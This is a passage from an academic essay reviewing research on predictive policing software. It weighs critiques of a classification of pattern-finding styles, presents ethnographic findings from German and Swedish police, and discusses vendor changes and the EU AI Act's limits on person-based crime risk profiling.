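Björn Karlsson discusses the article at more length, and comes closest to criticising it, in *The Digital Leviathan*, his 2024 doctoral thesis on the Danish police. He sorts research on predictive policing into four "paradigms", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared assumptions within which scientists work. Criminologists and computer scientists try to build better forecasts for the police. Critical theorists attack the growth of state surveillance, relying mostly on public documents and software companies' marketing. Legal scholars and others propose reforms. A more recent group studies how police actually use the software, and Karlsson counts the article among this group's earliest work.

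Karlsson values the article's mundane detail, for instance that the software adds points to a burglary's score if a window was drilled. Karlsson contrasts this detail with critics' earlier comparisons of predictive policing to the film and story *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Karlsson uses the article's evidence but not its classification into four styles, which Karlsson's summary does not mention.

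The summary also presents the article as an ethnographic study of the German police. Both parts of that description are debatable. The three authors' research at the time also covered Switzerland and, in Kaufmann's case, products from several countries. Egbert and Heimstädt write that there are hardly any ethnographic studies of predictive policing. The exceptions they name include Sarah Brayne's work with the Los Angeles police and a two-year Dutch study, but not the article. They describe Egbert and Leese's fieldwork as short visits that supplemented documents and interviews, and say that no researcher accompanied the patrols. Egbert did part of that fieldwork, so their more modest description is probably more accurate.

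Karlsson argues that the whole group of researchers has stayed almost entirely inside police organisations. They leave out the use of force, and often don't make clear how the police they describe relate to the state and to social order. This criticism is awkward for an article about politics. Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese locate the politics in the hidden choice of what to count, but a person whom officers stop and search in a marked street might locate it in the officers' power to do so.

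I think the objection points to a gap in the article rather than a mistake, since one can classify patterns without a theory of the state. But the gap matters for the claim about concealment. Karlsson found that the Danish police could hide their own biases and practices behind the image of an advanced system, and that they influenced the politicians who were supposed to control them. On this account, someone benefits when the reasoning stays hidden, but the article's abstract attributes the concealment to the patterns and does not mention who gains from it.

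Karlsson thanks both Egbert and Kaufmann for their feedback, and so is not a complete outsider. Karlsson's thesis also draws on Kaufmann's later writing on method, particularly the advice to "follow the data" through each stage of their use.

### One idea of crime or several?

Gatti's *Policing the poor through space* (2022) poses a more serious challenge to the article, although the essay does not cite it. Gatti urges critics of predictive policing to start with the concept of crime inside the tools, and to worry less about bias and technical faults. Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese take nearly the same position, but Gatti finds one old idea that keeps returning rather than the several ways of reasoning about crime that they identify.

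Gatti begins in France in 1829, when Adriano Balbi and André-Michel Guerry published maps that compared crime rates with levels of education. They connected crime with poverty, but attributed the concentration of property crime in the wealthy north to the greater opportunities there. Chicago sociologists later linked crime to run-down districts where poor workers and recent immigrants lived. From about 1980, a group of criminologists proposed ignoring social causes and studying only the target and its surroundings. Most place-based software follows this approach.

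According to Gatti, crime prediction never really stopped taking poverty into account. Researchers who compared burglary to an infection estimated how many offenders lived in a suburb from its unemployment, public housing and low-income households. Five of the nineteen markers in the Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System are purely economic, including average property value and the number of social benefits in each postcode area. Gatti concludes that predictive maps are still based on the idea that crime is how poor people make a living when they do not work for wages.

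The evidence fits some products better than others. PRECOBS needs no information about income, and the skilled professional offender on whom it is based is very unlike the destitute vagrant of the nineteenth century, so the styles do differ. Gatti's argument is stronger when applied to the earlier decision about which offences to forecast. A force could use several styles of pattern identification and apply them all to burglary. Police have plentiful records of burglary, with times and addresses, partly because governments have long made protecting property a priority. Gatti notes that the European Parliament sees the greatest opportunities for AI in law enforcement in financial crime, money laundering, terrorist financing and some cybercrime.

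A 2013 RAND Corporation guide, which the R Street Institute calls the field's foundational text, sorts predictive policing differently, by what police want to know. Its four categories are where and when crime will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a past crime, though the last is not really a forecast.

Hälterlein's *Epistemologies of predictive policing* is closer to the article. It sorts by the kind of science that produces the forecast (mathematical social science, social physics or machine learning), while Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese sort by how someone decides what counts as a pattern. Judging by the category names alone, PredPol's aftershock equation would belong to social physics and HunchLab to machine learning. Hälterlein's abstract does not mention any earlier classification, so it does not present these three categories as a correction of the article's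 four.

In both schemes, a method comes with a view of crime. Hälterlein argues that each approach directs police attention to particular crimes and criminals and away from others, and that each either confirms or changes the standing of criminologists' knowledge. Heה argues that some approaches let professionals understand the system they rely on, while others make it a black box, but Kaufmann and colleagues claim more broadly that patterns as such obscure the reasoning behind them.

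Egbert and Heimstädt's observations in the research unit of a German state criminal police office give the broader claim some support. Every Monday, the unit calculates a score between 0 and 100 for each residential area and puts the results on a server for the local police. The police publicly describe the method as especially transparent, because they can name the criminological theories and the data they use. Yet the standard email that accompanies the scores describes a score as an "estimated forecast value" rather than an "absolute probability", which the two researchers found circular. When they asked what this meant, staff in the unit often answered that they did not quite understand the score either. They referred the researchers to the score's developer, a data scientist who was unavailable that day.

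So even some of the people who sent out the forecasts found the method unclear, although it is based on well-known theories. This suggests that someone can know the theory of crime without understanding the number on the screen. It does not refute Hälterlein, since the forecasts come from a complicated statistical model and a simpler one might have been easier to explain.

The unit had also decided from the start not to track what local officers did with its forecasts, because it feared that they would feel monitored and reject the software. Its members could therefore only speculate about what happened to the scores on the street. Concealment runs in both directions, but the article's abstract mentions only one.

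### From patterns to predictions

Kaufmann's emphasis has changed since the article appeared. In the 2019 chapter based on interviews, Kaufmann wrote that policing software "prioritizes pattern detection as a mode of understanding the world". In the afterword to the 2025 volume edited by Galis and colleagues, Kaufmann writes that predictions "have become a mode of steering society". Kaufmann uses the word "patterns" there only in passing, in a remark about software that searches people's browsing for signs of radicalisation, and does not cite the article.

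The afterword instead splits the word "prediction" into "pre" and "diction". Kaufmann notes that many scholars have examined the "pre", meaning the turn towards acting before something happens. Kaufmann examines the "diction", meaning which words people choose, how they use them, what effects the words have, and whether the audience can understand them. The term "polycrisis", for instance, presents a society as facing many emergencies at once, which makes close surveillance and precautionary measures seem natural.

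Kaufmann returns to the earlier concern about concealment under the last of these headings. She discusses a chapter by Pernille Skjevrak and Helene Gundhus on a police programme that sorts young people into green, yellow and red categories. Officers rely mainly on the colour, which hides how the data were cleaned, the judgement used to assign the colour and sometimes even the factors involved. The Swiss patrols were in a similar position with their colour-coded risk maps, although those colours marked places rather than people.

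Kaufmann adds that undesired effects most often come from a failure to convey predictive knowledge to its audience. A finding by Skjevrak and Gundhus, reported in the same chapter, gives a reason to doubt this. To meet the organisation's efficiency targets, police sometimes watched individuals too closely, and conveying the predictions better would not remove that incentive.

The near absence of patterns shows little, because Kaufmann was commenting on other people's chapters, many of which deal with speed cameras, facial recognition and large databases rather than burglary forecasts. The editors also thank Kaufmann for substantial comments on the book, so it is not an independent verdict on Kaufmann's work.

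### Do the four styles still fit the software?

Fewer police forces now use the products that made predictive policing famous. Marciniak reports that some British and American forces have stopped using predictive policing. Los Angeles, where the term became popular, banned the practice after protests, according to *The Digital Leviathan*. In Germany, seven of the sixteen states had at least tried it, but as of December 2022 Egbert and Heimstädt knew of only three (Berlin, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia) that still used forecasting software. PRECOBS is not among the three systems they name.

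Some vendors changed what they sold. Marciniak writes that when PredPol became Geolitica, the company made patrol management the main feature. A product manager at one firm said that it had built the forecasting tools the academic literature offered, including near-repeat zones and maps of past crimes, but that it was unclear how a police force was supposed to combine them in its daily work. The change was partly one of emphasis, since the National Academies describe an early American product that was already labelled a "patrol management system" and suggested how police might respond to each forecast.

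Elsewhere, forecasting has become a minor function of a general data platform. Swedish police use a system called STATUS to search reports for possible series of crimes, find hot spots and check staff workload. In an interview for the volume edited by Galis and colleagues, one person told Mattes that STATUS could show that something was growing, but that "it's not like real predictions". The interviewee expected more from AI that could combine crime records with videos and pictures.

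The Swedish police plan to replace STATUS with KUPOL, which will draw hot-spot maps directly and include an index of how much harm each type of crime causes, so that analysts can look for "harm-spots". A street with ten bicycle thefts and one with a single serious assault might then swap places in the ranking, even though the crimes and their regularity were the same as before.

The four styles are ways of reasoning, so they do not become obsolete when a police force cancels a contract. A Swedish analyst who searches for burglaries with the same method of entry reasons much like the designers of PRECOBS. But the harm index also involves a judgement about which crimes matter most, which is separate from whether they form a pattern. On a platform, the analyst also chooses what to search for and presumably knows why. The reasoning is then more likely to be lost when the analyst passes results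 to the patrol than inside the software.

A Swedish operational coordinator described that step to Mattes. The coordinator asks officers whether they are seeing what the numbers show. When officers disagree, the coordinator said, "I tell them to look harder or the numbers are wrong". The coordinator therefore gives the pattern a good deal of authority over what officers notice, but accepts that the numbers may be wrong.

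Marciniak, who interviewed 18 police analysts and planners and 12 employees of software companies, sees a further problem in police forces' dependence on these companies. Many forces cannot maintain such software themselves, so they rent it from companies that run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers. They risk "epistemic lock-in", Marciniak's term for losing the ability to examine and revise how they turn data into knowledge. One developer thought the company could publish its prediction algorithms without losing its market position, because the difficult part was the "plumbing" behind them. If so, a police force could know exactly what its software treats as a pattern and still be unable to change it. The article's idea of concealment does not cover this kind of dependence.

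European law now restricts some predictive policing tools. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It still allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Because the ban covers predictions about persons, it does not apply to ordinary forecasts about places, such as those made by PRECOBS.

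Irena Barkane and Lolita Buka, whose chapter Kaufmann summarises in the afterword, consider the protection inadequate. They argue that the Act leaves member states to set the rules for exceptional uses, and that its national security exemption would allow even profiling by personality traits. Gatti, writing before the Act, questioned whether forecasts about places are less worrying than forecasts about individuals. A British tool that scored individuals used their postcodes, while Dutch and Italian place-based systems used the criminal records of people connected with an area. The ban also does not require a police force to tell its officers, or residents of the streets its burglary software flags, what the software counts as a pattern.
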